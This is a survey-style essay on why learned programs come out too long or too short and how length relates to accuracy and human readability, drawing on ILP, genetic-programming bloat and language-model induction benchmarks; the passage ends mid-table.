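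The counting argument assumes that examples are drawn independently. If a generator selects examples because short rivals to the correct formula fit them, that assumption fails, and a short formula's fit is weak evidence that it will work on new cases. Examples that a teacher or an adversary picks could have the same effect.

A third task hides some of the arrows. A formula passes if, in each world, the missing facts can be filled in so that it is right. This check is more permissive, and more formulas that were too long or too short passed it. GPT-5.4 passed on 93.5% of the 200 problems. Its formula was bloated on 29.5% of them and shorter than the planted one on 24.5%.

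### Length as a cause and length as a marker

Program length could be a cause of failure, in which case pushing a learner towards shorter programs would make its programs more accurate. Or it could be only a marker, if long programs tend to appear where something else has already gone wrong.

The length of a finished program can't cause its failures on new cases, as Webb's two ways of writing the same age range showed. Simplifying the 70-node formula after learning, without changing what it computes, would not correct any of its mistakes.

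On the main task, a model that finds the rule plausibly writes it in about 15 nodes, while a model that doesn't find it starts from a partial rule and adds conditions until the formula fits the given worlds. The 70-node formula looks like it was produced this way. If so, length would predict failure very well even if it didn't cause it. Forbidding long formulas would not help the model find the rule, and the model might return a short wrong formula or none.

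The comparison within problems can't settle this question because it compares answers from different models. The model with the compact formula may simply be the one that found the rule.

INDUCTION's design also favours short formulas. The planted formulas are small, so a formula close to the truth is always short. If the planted formulas had 100 nodes, a 15-node formula that fitted the given worlds would usually be wrong, and the successful answers would be long. Batzoglou acknowledges that the template library can introduce bias and that the planted formula may not be the shortest that fits.

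Measuring the larger of the two gaps also requires knowing the planted formula's size, since "compact" and "bloated" are defined relative to it. A learner doesn't have this size and can only compare the lengths of its candidates, so the gap of 36.4 points between the shortest and longest answers is more relevant to its choice.

The counting argument still gives good reason to expect a formula with hundreds of extra nodes to fail on new cases. An easy problem has six worlds of five to seven objects, so it supplies at most 42 labels. There are so many possible formulas of 70 nodes that some wrong ones are bound to fit 42 labels. But the argument gives little reason to prefer a 15-node formula to a 17-node one.

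### The smallest programs in 25 domains

Testing whether a preference for small programs improves accuracy requires changing the preference and keeping everything else the same. Hocquette and Cropper did this with Popper, the ILP system that searches for the smallest program. They extended it to support seven cost functions that rank programs differently, and they set no time limit, so it returned a program that provably had the lowest cost among all those the task allowed. Earlier comparisons used learners that might miss the best program, so a bad result could have come from the search instead of the preference.

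The seven cost functions combine false positives, false negatives and size in literals. "Then" in the table below means the next quantity only breaks ties in the previous one. The rankings are by accuracy on new cases in 25 domains, and several functions can share a place.

| Cost function | What it minimises | Ranked first | In top three | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErrorSize | all errors, then size | 15 | 20 | 87% |
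| MDL | errors plus size | 10 | 15 | 83% |
| FpFnSize | false positives, then false negatives, then size | 8 | under 12 | |
| Error | all errors | 7 | 16 | 88% |
| FnFpSize | false negatives, then false positives, then size | 5 | under 12 | |
| FpFn | false positives, then false negatives | 4 | under 12 | |
| FnFp | false negatives, then false positives | 3 | under 12 | |

Using size to break ties raised the number of first places in the rankings in each of the three pairs, for example from 7 for Error to 15 for ErrorSize. Mean accuracy doesn't show the same advantage for small programs, with 88% for Error and 87% for ErrorSize. The two measures can differ because a ranking ignores the margin of a win. Breaking ties by size often raised accuracy a little, but in a few domains it lowered accuracy by more.

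| Domain | Tasks | Positive examples | Negative examples | Effect of also minimising size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings (text editing) | 328 | 5 | 0 | +2 points with Error, +3 with FnFp, +1 with FpFn |
| Zendo (a guessing game) | 4 | 100 | 100 | +1 with Error |
| List functions | 250 | 57 | 7,520 | none with Error or FpFn |
| Alzheimer (drug design) | 4 | 354 | 354 | −4 with Error |
| NELL (facts about sport) | 1 | 210 | 420 | −8 with FnFp |

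The example counts are averages per task. In many other domains, minimising size did not change accuracy. Across domains, the accuracies of Error and ErrorSize had a correlation of 1.00 when rounded.

Hocquette and Cropper suggest that the effect depends on where the data come from. Researchers usually build artificial problems around a simple rule, which suits a preference for small programs. Drug data and facts from the web contain errors and more complicated relationships. The difference between minimising program size and ignoring it was statistically significant on the artificial domains but not on the real ones.

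This explanation doesn't cover every case. Minimising size helped with all three cost functions on the text-editing tasks, which come from requests that users posted on forums. Hocquette and Cropper attribute this to recursion. A recursive program can handle strings of any length with a few literals, so a search for small programs tends to find it. The tasks also have only five examples each. Breaking ties by size improved accuracy in general when there were fewer than ten positive examples, which makes sense because few examples leave many programs tied.

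### Why MDL needs many positive examples

The MDL cost function adds a program's size to its number of errors, so saving a literal can make up for an extra mistake, which it never can under ErrorSize. When positive examples are scarce, a general rule may therefore avoid too few errors to justify its size, just as a list can beat the red-car rule when there are only two trains.

The UW-CSE domain, which describes the people and courses of a university department, has 64 positive examples. With ErrorSize, Popper found a program of size 5 that covers five positive and two negative examples, so it makes 61 errors (59 missed positives and two covered negatives). The empty program makes 64 errors because it misses every positive. ErrorSize therefore ranks the size-5 program higher. MDL adds program size to the number of errors, which gives a score of 61 + 5 = 66 for that program and 64 for the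 empty one, so Popper learns nothing with MDL.

On the text-editing tasks, a program that explains all five examples scores better under minimum description length (MDL) than the empty program only if it has at most four literals. MDL also returned nothing on a satellite battery-fault task with fewer than ten positive examples. With so few positive examples, its accuracy was significantly lower than that of the other functions, but with more than 100 it was the best of the seven.

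MDL's mean accuracy of 83% doesn't show how often its programs label every case negative. UW-CSE has 24,585 negative examples, so a program that does this is right on about 99.7% of the training data. When Hocquette and Cropper gave positive and negative cases equal weight, MDL had the lowest score of the seven functions. It had higher precision than most of the others, meaning that the cases it labelled positive were more often positive.

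In the Alzheimer data, the two ways of preferring small programs had opposite effects. Breaking ties by size lowered accuracy by four points, but MDL had the best accuracy of all seven functions, at 71%. The data contain errors, and Error and ErrorSize may fit some of the wrong labels because both select the program that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. MDL has some protection because it adds a literal only if doing so removes more than one mistake. Its advantage here came from tolerating training errors, and small size by itself did not help.

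### How both results can hold

The two studies compare very different ranges of length. INDUCTION's bloated formulas are at least 26 nodes above the planted size, and a few are hundreds above it. Popper never produces anything comparable, because each task restricts the form its rules may take and Popper discards obviously redundant rules under every cost function, including those that ignore size. Turning off the preference for small programs therefore gives somewhat longer programs, but rarely formulas pieced together from separate cases like those GPT-5.2 wrote.

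Extra length also does not always change a program's answers. On the list functions, Popper's longer programs mostly added literals that had no effect on which cases they covered, and their accuracy was the same. In the 70-node formula, the extra conditions did change the answers. Counting nodes or literals does not separate these two kinds of length, although only length that changes the answers can be associated with more errors.

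Length also can't be a sign of a failed search in Popper, because Popper examines or rules out every program the task allows. If it returns a long program, either no shorter program had as low a cost or the cost function ignored size. A language model may write a long formula because it missed a short one that fits, and GPT-5.4's answer to the INDUCTION problem above proves that such a formula existed. This is the main reason to think that length in language models' formulas is largely a marker of incomplete search. Length is a much weaker warning sign when the search is complete.

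The older decision-tree experiments fit this account. Murphy and Pazzani also built every consistent tree of the kind they considered, so their results can't be explained by a search that missed some trees. Trees much larger than the smallest consistent ones still made more errors, which the number of possible trees can explain. Small differences in size near the minimum did not reliably predict errors.

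When choosing among programs that fit the examples, how much they differ in length therefore matters more than which is shorter. A formula several times as long as another that fits the same examples is probably wrong, unless the examples were selected so that wrong short formulas would fit them. If two programs differ in length by only a literal or two, the evidence from real data gives no general reason to pick the shorter one.

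Neither study shows how a language model would respond to stronger pressure to be brief. Batzoglou told every model to prefer simple formulas and did not systematically vary that instruction. GPT-5.2 still returned a bloated formula on 24.3% of the problems, about fifty times as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash. A direct test would give one model the same problems with and without a length limit, and count how often the limit led it to replace a long, incorrect formula with a short, correct one.

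## Why some learned programs come out too long and others too short

Learned programs can be shorter than the ground truth as well as longer. Some language models write programs that are far too short, and people who get a puzzle wrong often seem to have settled on a rule simpler than the right one. Research on programs that are too long began earlier, in genetic programming.

### Growth without gain in genetic programming

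A genetic programming run usually starts with a population of small random programs. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that the average program size often stayed about the same for some generations and then grew rapidly, usually with no matching rise in scores. They called this bloat. Some growth is necessary because small random programs rarely solve anything, so the term covers only growth that brings little or no improvement. Batzoglou uses the word for a single oversized formula, but in genetic programming it describes a change in a population over time.

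Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, argue that scoring programs by their results is enough to cause this growth:

1. The score depends on what a program does and stays the same throughout the run.
2. Improvements become rare after a while. The search then mainly finds programs that score the same as existing ones, and selection removes those that score worse.
3. Any given behaviour has many more long versions than short ones.
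4. A random search with no preference about length therefore finds long versions more often, and the average length rises.

The third step is easy to check in a small case. Suppose formulas can use three attributes (red car, long car and roofed car) joined by "and" and "or". For each size, the table shows how many formulas there are and how many of them classify every possible train exactly as "red car" does.

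| Nodes | Possible formulas | Equivalent to "red car" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 216 | 24 | 11% |
| 7 | 3,240 | 328 | 10% |
| 9 | 54,432 | 5,280 | 10% |

One of the five-node versions is "red, or both red and long". All 5,635 versions get the same score on any set of trains, and 94% of them have nine nodes. The share of formulas that work hardly changes after the first row, so the number of working formulas grows almost as fast as the total.

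Langdon and Poli tested the argument on a standard exercise in which a program steers a simulated ant along a broken trail of food. They compared runs that selected programs by score with runs that did not, and found that selection caused the growth. Long programs are more numerous with or without selection, but crossover, the usual way of producing new programs, does not change the average size by itself. It swaps randomly chosen pieces between two parents, and on average removes as much code as it inserts.

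With crossover of this kind, the expected average size in the next generation depends only on the sizes of the programs selected as parents. If half the programs have 10 nodes and half have 20, and all are equally likely to be selected, the expected average stays at 15. If 60% of the selected parents are 20-node programs, it rises to 16. Any explanation of bloat therefore has to show why long programs are selected more often than their share of the population.

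### Other explanations of bloat

Several rival theories explain excess length without relying on the number of long programs. One is that extra code protects a program's offspring. Crossover damages most programs, so a program leaves more successful descendants if they behave as it does. If 5 of a program's 10 nodes affect its answers, a random change to one node hits a working part half the time. If the program has 50 nodes and the same 5 matter, this happens a tenth of the time.

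Another theory attributes program growth to the position of inactive code, which tends to be near the bottom of the syntax tree, where branches are small. A crossover that replaces only inactive code leaves the score unchanged, so the child survives. The removed branch is smaller than average and its replacement is average-sized, so the surviving children tend to be slightly larger than their parents.

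A later explanation is that programs grow because selection removes those that are too short. Repeated crossover leaves the average size unchanged but produces a very large number of tiny programs, many with a single node. On most practical problems these have no chance of scoring well, so selection discards them and keeps programs that are larger than average. The next round of crossover then produces more tiny programs, which are discarded in turn.

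These mechanisms could all operate in the same run. By the late 2000s, researchers still had not agreed on an explanation.

### Bloat without overfitting, and overfitting without bloat

Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010) report in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming* that then-recent work had clearly shown that removing bloat does not necessarily remove overfitting, or vice versa. Overfitting is when a program does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. If longer programs fit the examples by luck more often, preventing bloat should also prevent overfitting. Other experiments in genetic programming have found little or no correlation between the size of an evolved program and its accuracy on new cases.

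Some learned programs come out too long because they contain inactive code. For example, "red, or both red and long" has four more nodes than "red" and makes the same mistakes. Others can come out too short because a small program can compute a very irregular function. The formula sin(1000x) has only four nodes, but it completes about 159 waves between x = 0 and x = 1, so it can easily pass near scattered data points by accident.

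Vanneschi and colleagues therefore proposed separate measures of bloat, overfitting and functional complexity (the complexity of what a program computes). They tried the measures on one simple test function and two real regression problems. They described the results as encouraging, but presented the measures mainly as tools for later research.

### Language models that write too little

A language model writes a program according to patterns it learned in training, without the population and crossover of genetic programming. It therefore doesn't try long programs simply because more of them exist, and its programs can be either too long or too short.

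*PBEBench* (Naik, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on a task inspired by the way a language's sounds change over time. The hidden program is a series of text replacements. For example, c → wa replaces every "c" in a word with "wa". The order matters because one replacement can create or remove letters that a later one would replace. In the easier version of the benchmark, the model sees five words before and after the program runs, and must find replacements that correctly transform all five. The hidden programs have two to five replacements.

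A program's size is the total number of letters on both sides of its replacements, so c → wa has size 3. The ground-truth programs average 11.63.

| Model | Problems solved | Average program size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 10.58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 10.93 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 53.9% | 13.44 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41.9% | 6.57 |
| o4-mini | 36.3% | 4.08 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 29.7% | 13.35 |
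| o3-mini | 19.6% | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 3.8% | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 1.8% | 14.89 |
| Codestral-22B | 1.1% | 15.40 |

Of the 21 models, 11 wrote programs that were shorter on average than the ground truth, and ten wrote longer ones. All five OpenAI models were in the shorter group and all six Claude models were in the longer group, although the researchers ran Claude 4 Opus on only a fifth of the problems to save money. A model's accuracy doesn't predict whether its programs will be too short or too long. Qwen3-Coder and Codestral both solved almost nothing, but one wrote programs less than a third of the right size and the other wrote programs a third too large.

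Naik and colleagues suggest that short answers are a sign of too little thinking and long ones of too much. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen3-32B. It wrote some of the longest programs when it answered without reasoning first, and its programs were less than half as long when it did reason.

These averages include failed answers, so they do not measure complexity bias, which concerns only programs that fit the examples. For example, a typical two-step program has a size of about 8. If o3-mini's correct answers were that size, they would contribute about 1.6 to its average, and the four fifths of problems it failed would add almost nothing. It probably gave empty or nearly empty answers to most of those because it had found no solution, rather than because it favors simple rules.

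The rules of the task also limit the length of an answer. The verifier runs at most five replacements, and each side of a replacement can have at most three letters, so the largest program it will run has size 30. Because the words have up to six letters, a model also can't replace each whole word with its final form. These limits mostly rule out an enumeration like the one GPT-5 nano wrote for the trains.

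Finally, the generator picks the replacements at random, so they may not be the shortest that work. Suppose it produces a → x followed by x → b, and none of the original words contains an "x". The single replacement a → b gives the same result at half the size. GPT-5's average of 10.58 could partly reflect such shortcuts.

### Correct programs shorter than the reference

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) observed that a model wrote short programs while usually getting them right. They trained a small language model on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which commands such as "move" and "turn left" steer a robot around a grid. Each program had six to ten commands and came after five pairs of grids showing the robot's world before and after the program ran. The model learned only to predict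 the next piece of text, with no verifier or reward.

By the end of training, Jin and Rinard's model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new problems. On problems like those in its training data, its programs were shorter on average than the reference programs. Jin and Rinard attribute this partly to always choosing the most probable next command when generating programs. But the programs became more accurate while remaining shorter than the ones the model had learned from.

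Random Karel programs can contain commands that have no effect, such as a left turn followed by a right turn, or an attempt to move into an obstacle. When a reference program contains such commands, the model could leave them out and produce a shorter program that is still correct.

### More hypotheses than the observations need

In another benchmark, models mostly erred by adding too much. *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) introduces this benchmark, InAbHyD, which consists of small invented worlds. For example, a model told that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are "dalpists" and that all three are "rainy" should propose that dalpists are rainy. Larger worlds arrange the invented kinds in a tree of kinds and subkinds and hide several facts at once. The model has to propose hypotheses that, together with the known facts, explain every observation.

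The researchers score an answer by how much work its hypotheses do. They count how often the proofs of the observations use each hypothesis, take the average, and divide it by the same average for the ground truth. An answer that leaves an observation unexplained scores 0. Their worked example uses real animals, and the ground truth has three hypotheses, each used three times:

| Ground truth | Uses | Candidate answer | Uses |
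|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 | Fae is a tiger | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 | All mammals are hairy | 3 |
| All rodents are mammals | 3 | All rats are mammals | 2 |
| | | All squirrels are mammals | 1 |
| | | All cats are hairy | 1 |
| **Average** | **3** | **Average** | **2** |

The candidate explains everything but scores only 0.67. It replaces the general statement about rodents with two narrower ones, and its last hypothesis is unnecessary because cats are mammals. An answer that merely repeated the observations would use each hypothesis once and score 0.33.

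For each of 100 questions, three people with graduate degrees in technical subjects picked the most concise of three explanations that accounted for the observations. The score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length and the 33% that would be expected from guessing.

With one hidden fact and the smallest trees, all five models in the main comparison explained the observations and matched the ground truth more than 80% of the time. With several hidden facts, accuracy fell quickly as the trees got taller:

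| Tree height | Known facts | Observations | Hidden facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | above 80% |
| 2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 3.5 | below 50%, except for GPT-4o |
| 3 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 4.6 | lower again |
| 4 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | all observations explained at least 20% of the time, but very few exact matches |

The numbers of facts and observations are averages. At height 4, models that explained all the observations usually used hypotheses other than the intended ones. GPT-4o sorted the errors by type, and unnecessary hypotheses were the most common type at every height. A typical answer included both "all gompers are rainy" and "all dropants are rainy", though one of the given facts was that every dropant is a gomper.

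Eight worked examples with trees of the same height improved scores on the taller trees, while simpler examples made little difference. Sun and Saparov also looked for an effect of RLVR by comparing Llama 3 70B with a version that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. They found only moderate gains from reasoning methods in general. The comparison is indirect because DeepSeek trained the Llama version to imitate the output of R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, without applying reinforcement learning to the Llama version itself.

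The benchmark's design partly determines the direction of these errors. Sun and Saparov chose each ground truth to be the explanation with the fewest new hypotheses, so a complete explanation can have more hypotheses than the ground truth but not fewer. The results therefore show that models often fail to find the most economical explanation, but they can't show whether models prefer long explanations to short ones.

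### Wrong answers to ARC puzzles

People seem to err in the opposite direction. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied 7,402 wrong attempts from a collection of answers by more than 1,700 people.

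The participants drew grids instead of writing programs, so the researchers had to reconstruct the rules. They took a correct program for the puzzle and asked a language model to change a few lines to produce the person's wrong grid. They ran the altered program, kept it if it reproduced the grid, and deleted any lines that no longer affected the result. This worked for 49.1% of the attempts.

On the puzzles where people had written the correct programs, the altered programs had 19.1% fewer lines than the originals. On a second set, where a language model had written the correct programs, they had 24.3% fewer. One puzzle requires trying all eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and choosing the one that matches the surrounding cells. Some people apparently always flipped the pattern the same way, which made 14 lines of the correct program unnecessary.

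The method is biased towards short programs. The language model could replace lines but not add any, so an altered program could not be longer than the original. To measure this effect, LeGris and colleagues applied the same procedure to correct answers, which became 5.2% shorter on the first set and 2.7% shorter on the second. Subtracting these figures leaves about 14 and 22 percentage points that the procedure alone does not explain.

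The control cannot correct for errors that are missing from the data. If someone gave a wrong answer because their rule had an extra step, the method would often fail to find a program for it, and the attempt would be counted in the half that the researchers could not explain. The results are good evidence that many human errors are simplifications, but they don't show how many are elaborations.

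LeGris and colleagues also gave the puzzles to two language models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. The accuracy figures cover 400 puzzles, but the length figures cover only the 56 on which people and every version of the models made at least one error.

| Model | Accuracy | Programs for errors, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% shorter |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% shorter |
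| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% shorter |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% shorter |

Less accurate solvers produced simpler wrong rules. When people are included in the comparison, each additional 10 points of accuracy went with about 3 points less shortening, though there are only five data points. LeGris and colleagues think both people and models stop searching when a rule seems good enough. People's errors also got simpler as the correct program got longer, which fits with them saving effort on difficult rules.

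### A filter that mostly removes short programs

Many of the people's wrong rules would have failed a verifier. LeGris and colleagues ran the reconstructed programs on the examples the participants had seen. They estimate that 1.7% of the modelled errors came from rules that fit all of the examples, 20.9% from rules that fit some but not all, and the remaining 77% or so from rules that fit none. Even for Qwen3.5-27B, only 6.7% of the errors came from rules that fit every example.

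This may explain why the errors on ARC are short while the formulas and lists that pass verifiers elsewhere are long. A rule that leaves out a necessary condition will usually get some example wrong, so the verifier rejects it. A rule with unnecessary conditions passes if they cause no errors on the examples. The programs that pass could therefore be too long on average, even if the learner's first attempts were mostly too short.

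Suppose a learner writes 100 programs, of which 60 are too short, 20 are right and 20 are too long. If 5% of the short programs, all of the right ones and half of the long ones pass the check, 3 short, 20 right and 10 long programs remain. Short programs were three times as common as long ones before the check, but long ones are more than three times as common as short ones after it. The crossover explanation of bloat relies on the same kind of elimination, repeated in every generation.

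The ARC study supports only the first half of this account. Its unfiltered errors were mostly simplifications, and checking them against the examples would have rejected all but 1.7% of them. That leaves about 60 attempts, and the method could not have represented any of those attempts' rules as longer than the correct program.

Evidence from the other studies is mixed on whether unfiltered errors tend to be short and programs that fit the examples tend to be long. Codestral failed 98.9% of the PBEBench problems, but its programs were longer than the ground truth on average. Jin and Rinard's model was right over 90% of the time, and its programs were shorter than the references. Filtering out programs that fail the examples also can't explain differences between models that face the same check, such as GPT-5.2's many bloated formulas in INDUCTION and Gemini 3.5 Flash's very few.

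Part of the explanation is purely logical. Every set of examples has a smallest program that fits them all, but no largest one unless the task limits program size. If the ground-truth program is the smallest that fits, as in InAbHyD, then any fitting program of a different size is too long. If the ground truth is larger than it needs to be, a learner can fit the examples with a shorter program, as the Karel programs illustrate.

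With few examples, the smallest program that fits is often smaller than the ground truth, as it was in nearly all of Murphy and Pazzani's decision-tree trials. Adding examples can rule out programs that used to fit but can't make a rejected program fit again, so the size of the smallest fitting program either rises or stays the same. A verifier with more examples therefore accepts fewer short incorrect programs, but long incorrect ones can still pass.

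When a learner simply lists its examples, the resulting program can be too short or too long, depending on how many examples there are. Measured in literals, a list of two eastbound trains is shorter than the red-car rule, while a list of ten is longer.

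## What long programs cost the people who read them

Two programs can give the same answer for every possible train and still differ in how hard they are to read. Short programs might therefore be worth having for their readability, even if they were no more accurate than long ones.

ILP researchers have long treated readable output as one of their field's main advantages. Cropper and Dumančić quote Srinivasan and colleagues, who argued in 1994 that a scientific theory must be understandable and open to criticism as well as fit the data. In one of their examples, from drug design, a learned rule predicts which of two drugs will be more active. Its conditions concern properties, such as flexibility, of the chemical groups at particular positions on each molecule. A chemist can compare each condition with known chemistry, which would be impossible with a table of numerical weights.

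### One rule and ten cases

Suppose ten of 20 trains go east. One program is the red-car rule, which has three literals. Another has ten clauses, one for each eastbound train, and each clause has four conditions that no westbound train fully meets. For example, one clause might require three cars, a short first car, an open last car and a circular load. Both programs classify all 20 trains correctly, so they get the same score on an extensional check, but a person who works with them has to read three literals in the first and 40 conditions in the second.

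Someone inspecting the red-car rule has one claim to judge, supported by ten eastbound trains. The other program makes ten claims, each supported by only one train, and a reader can understand every clause of it without learning anything about why the trains go east.

A person can predict what the rule will do with a new train by looking for a red car. With the program that lists ten cases, they have to check the train against each one in turn, and can answer "not eastbound" only after ruling out all ten. They also can't say in advance what kinds of trains this program will get wrong.

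A long program is also harder to correct. If orange cars turn out to count as well as red ones, a person can add one clause to the rule. With the list, they have to work out which of the ten cases are affected, and the easiest repair is to add an eleventh case for the train that exposed the error.

How hard a program is to read depends on more than its length. A list of ten names, such as `eastbound(train0)`, is also longer than the rule, but anyone can see at a glance that it is a list. Readers take much longer to recognise a list when it consists of ten detailed descriptions.

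### Testing whether people can use a learned program

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning partly by its effect on people. A weak learner improves its own predictions with more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than they would have by studying the examples alone.

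In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested how well people understand programs. They defined a program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog. The researchers disguised the relation "grandparent" as a fact about invented chemicals so that the students could not rely on what they knew about families.

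One group of 22 students tried to find the rule from examples. Thirteen wrote an answer, and only one was right. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 on seven questions about the relation. Their average rose to 5.24 after the researchers showed them the four-clause program that the ILP system Metagol had learned. Practice can't explain most of this gain, because a second group that saw the program without first attempting the task averaged 4.33.

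The experiment shows that people can use a learned program they could not have found themselves. Nobody received a longer version, so the experiment didn't test whether the program's length mattered.

An earlier experiment in the same paper did vary program length. It tested 78 students on four family relations, with and without a helper predicate, `p1`, that meant "parent". The helper reduces the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight clauses, one for each combination of mothers and fathers, to three. The table covers three of the relations, and its last three columns combine the versions with and without the helper.

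| Relation | Literals without helper | Literals with helper | Students who named it correctly | Average score, correct name | Average score, wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 12 | 7 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 32 | 8 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 10 | 9 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The helper made the great-grandparent program four times shorter but had little effect on scores. It helped only when the program used meaningless names and the students had not yet tried to say what the relation was. Even then, the gain was about 1.6 points and only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

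"Ancestor" was the hardest relation although its program was short. Its definition is recursive (it refers to itself), so a reader has to follow it through several generations. "Great-grandparent" has up to 32 literals, but they repeat one pattern, so a student who sees it can skip most of the text.

Students who could name a relation answered more questions correctly. The name may have helped them, or they may have thought of it because they already understood the program. Asking students to think of a name before the questions did not improve their answers, which favours the second explanation.

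### When an explanation makes people worse

A learned program can also leave people worse off than they would be without one. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), using the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming territories from a set of nine, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

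In the first test, participants from a crowdsourcing site chose moves in game positions that they could win in one, two or three moves. They then studied nine worked examples and took a second test. Half of them also saw explanations, in words and pictures, derived from a learned program. The main analysis covered 58 people with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group.

The explanations made no difference to performance on one-move wins, improved it on two-move wins (p = 0.028), and worsened it on three-move wins (p = 0.005). The two-move strategy is to leave yourself with two "pairs" and your opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The three-move strategy adds conditions on two further positions, and its full definition has seven clauses.

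Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window", which sets two requirements for a helpful explanation:

- **The program must be small enough to learn.** From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers put the limit at about two clauses for the crowdsourced group and four for a small group of students. They model learning as a search through possible programs. With the game's vocabulary, each extra clause multiplies the number of programs by 32, so there are about a million with four clauses and 34 billion with seven.
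- **The program must save mental work.** Applying it has to take less effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for one-move wins fails this test, because it only tells the player to find a winning move.

The second requirement separates reading effort from length. An earlier system, MIGO, learned a two-move strategy without the idea of a pair. Its rule is to make a move after which the opponent can't win immediately and has no reply that stops you from winning. To check this, a player has to imagine every reply, whereas counting pairs takes one look at the board. Yet MIGO's rule and the pair-counting rule both have two clauses and six literals, not including the definitions they rely on. The researchers calculated the difference in effort but did not test people on MIGO's version.

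The evidence for a limit of a few clauses is weaker. Three-move wins are harder to find and also need longer explanations, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of length. The researchers also estimated the limit from the game whose results it is meant to explain. Their earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well.

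Teaching a long program in stages may reduce the harm. In the follow-up *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity.

### Lines of text and ideas to remember

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects of length and new ideas separately. Its rules described the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that no participant had relevant knowledge. Each line gave a condition and a result, such as "rainy and grumpy" leading to dairy or vegetables. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether one would still hold if the facts changed.

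The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed answers from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over an answer. The table gives the average extra time, in seconds, for a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each result | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
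| Defining concepts by name instead of writing them out in place | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Only the two changes involving concepts had statistically significant effects in both settings. Extra lines and items had significant effects in one setting, and repetition had none in either. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, possibly because the instructions put accuracy before speed.

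At about a second per line, a ten-line set of rules takes only about eight seconds longer to use than a two-line set. But a person answering a question about one alien can find the line that applies and skip the rest. In the experiment on concepts, the researchers made every concept necessary for the answer, which probably explains part of the difference between one second and six. Someone checking a whole program can't skip lines either, so one second per line probably understates the time it takes to review a long list of cases.

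A reader can have far fewer ideas to hold in mind than there are symbols. Lage and colleagues illustrate this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, a named helper function can let the reader treat several lines of a program as one familiar step.

Helpers often make the program text longer. Moving k literals into a helper that the program uses u times changes its size by k + 1 + u − ku literals. A helper used once adds two literals. One that replaces three literals leaves the size unchanged if used twice and saves two literals if used three times. A learner that minimises the number of literals will therefore never create a helper for a single use, however much it would help a reader. The same calculation applies to systems that learn libraries of reusable functions.

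Whether a helper method makes code easier to read depends on what it replaces. In *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 beginners as they worked out what short programs would print. Each program had two versions that did the same thing, one with all the steps together and the other with some of them in a named helper. The helper cut the time spent on the relevant code by 70% to 79% in two of the eight tasks, but increased it by 108% to 167% in three others.

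Using a helper function added three lines to a program that calculates a factorial and three to one that calculates the area of a square. The helper was useful for the factorial, which needs a loop. For the square, it contained only one multiplication, and the beginners kept looking back and forth between its name and its contents. Many in a separate group of 58 beginners said they preferred programs with helpers, but their preferences did not always match how well the beginners who took the tests performed.

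These results suggest that a helper saves effort when the reader can trust its name and skip its definition. Lage and colleagues' participants had to look up every named concept, so the names only added a step. In the family experiment, students had to work out that `p1` stood for "parent" before the name meant anything to them. Experienced programmers may benefit more from helpers than these studies indicate, since nearly all the evidence comes from students, beginners and crowdsourced participants.

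### Why longer rules can seem more convincing

People can find a rule easy to use and still not believe it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call these two qualities comprehensibility and plausibility. They showed people pairs of learned rules, one usually longer than the other, and asked which was more plausible. The rules in a pair mostly covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally accurate. In the table, a positive correlation means that people preferred the longer rule.

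| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
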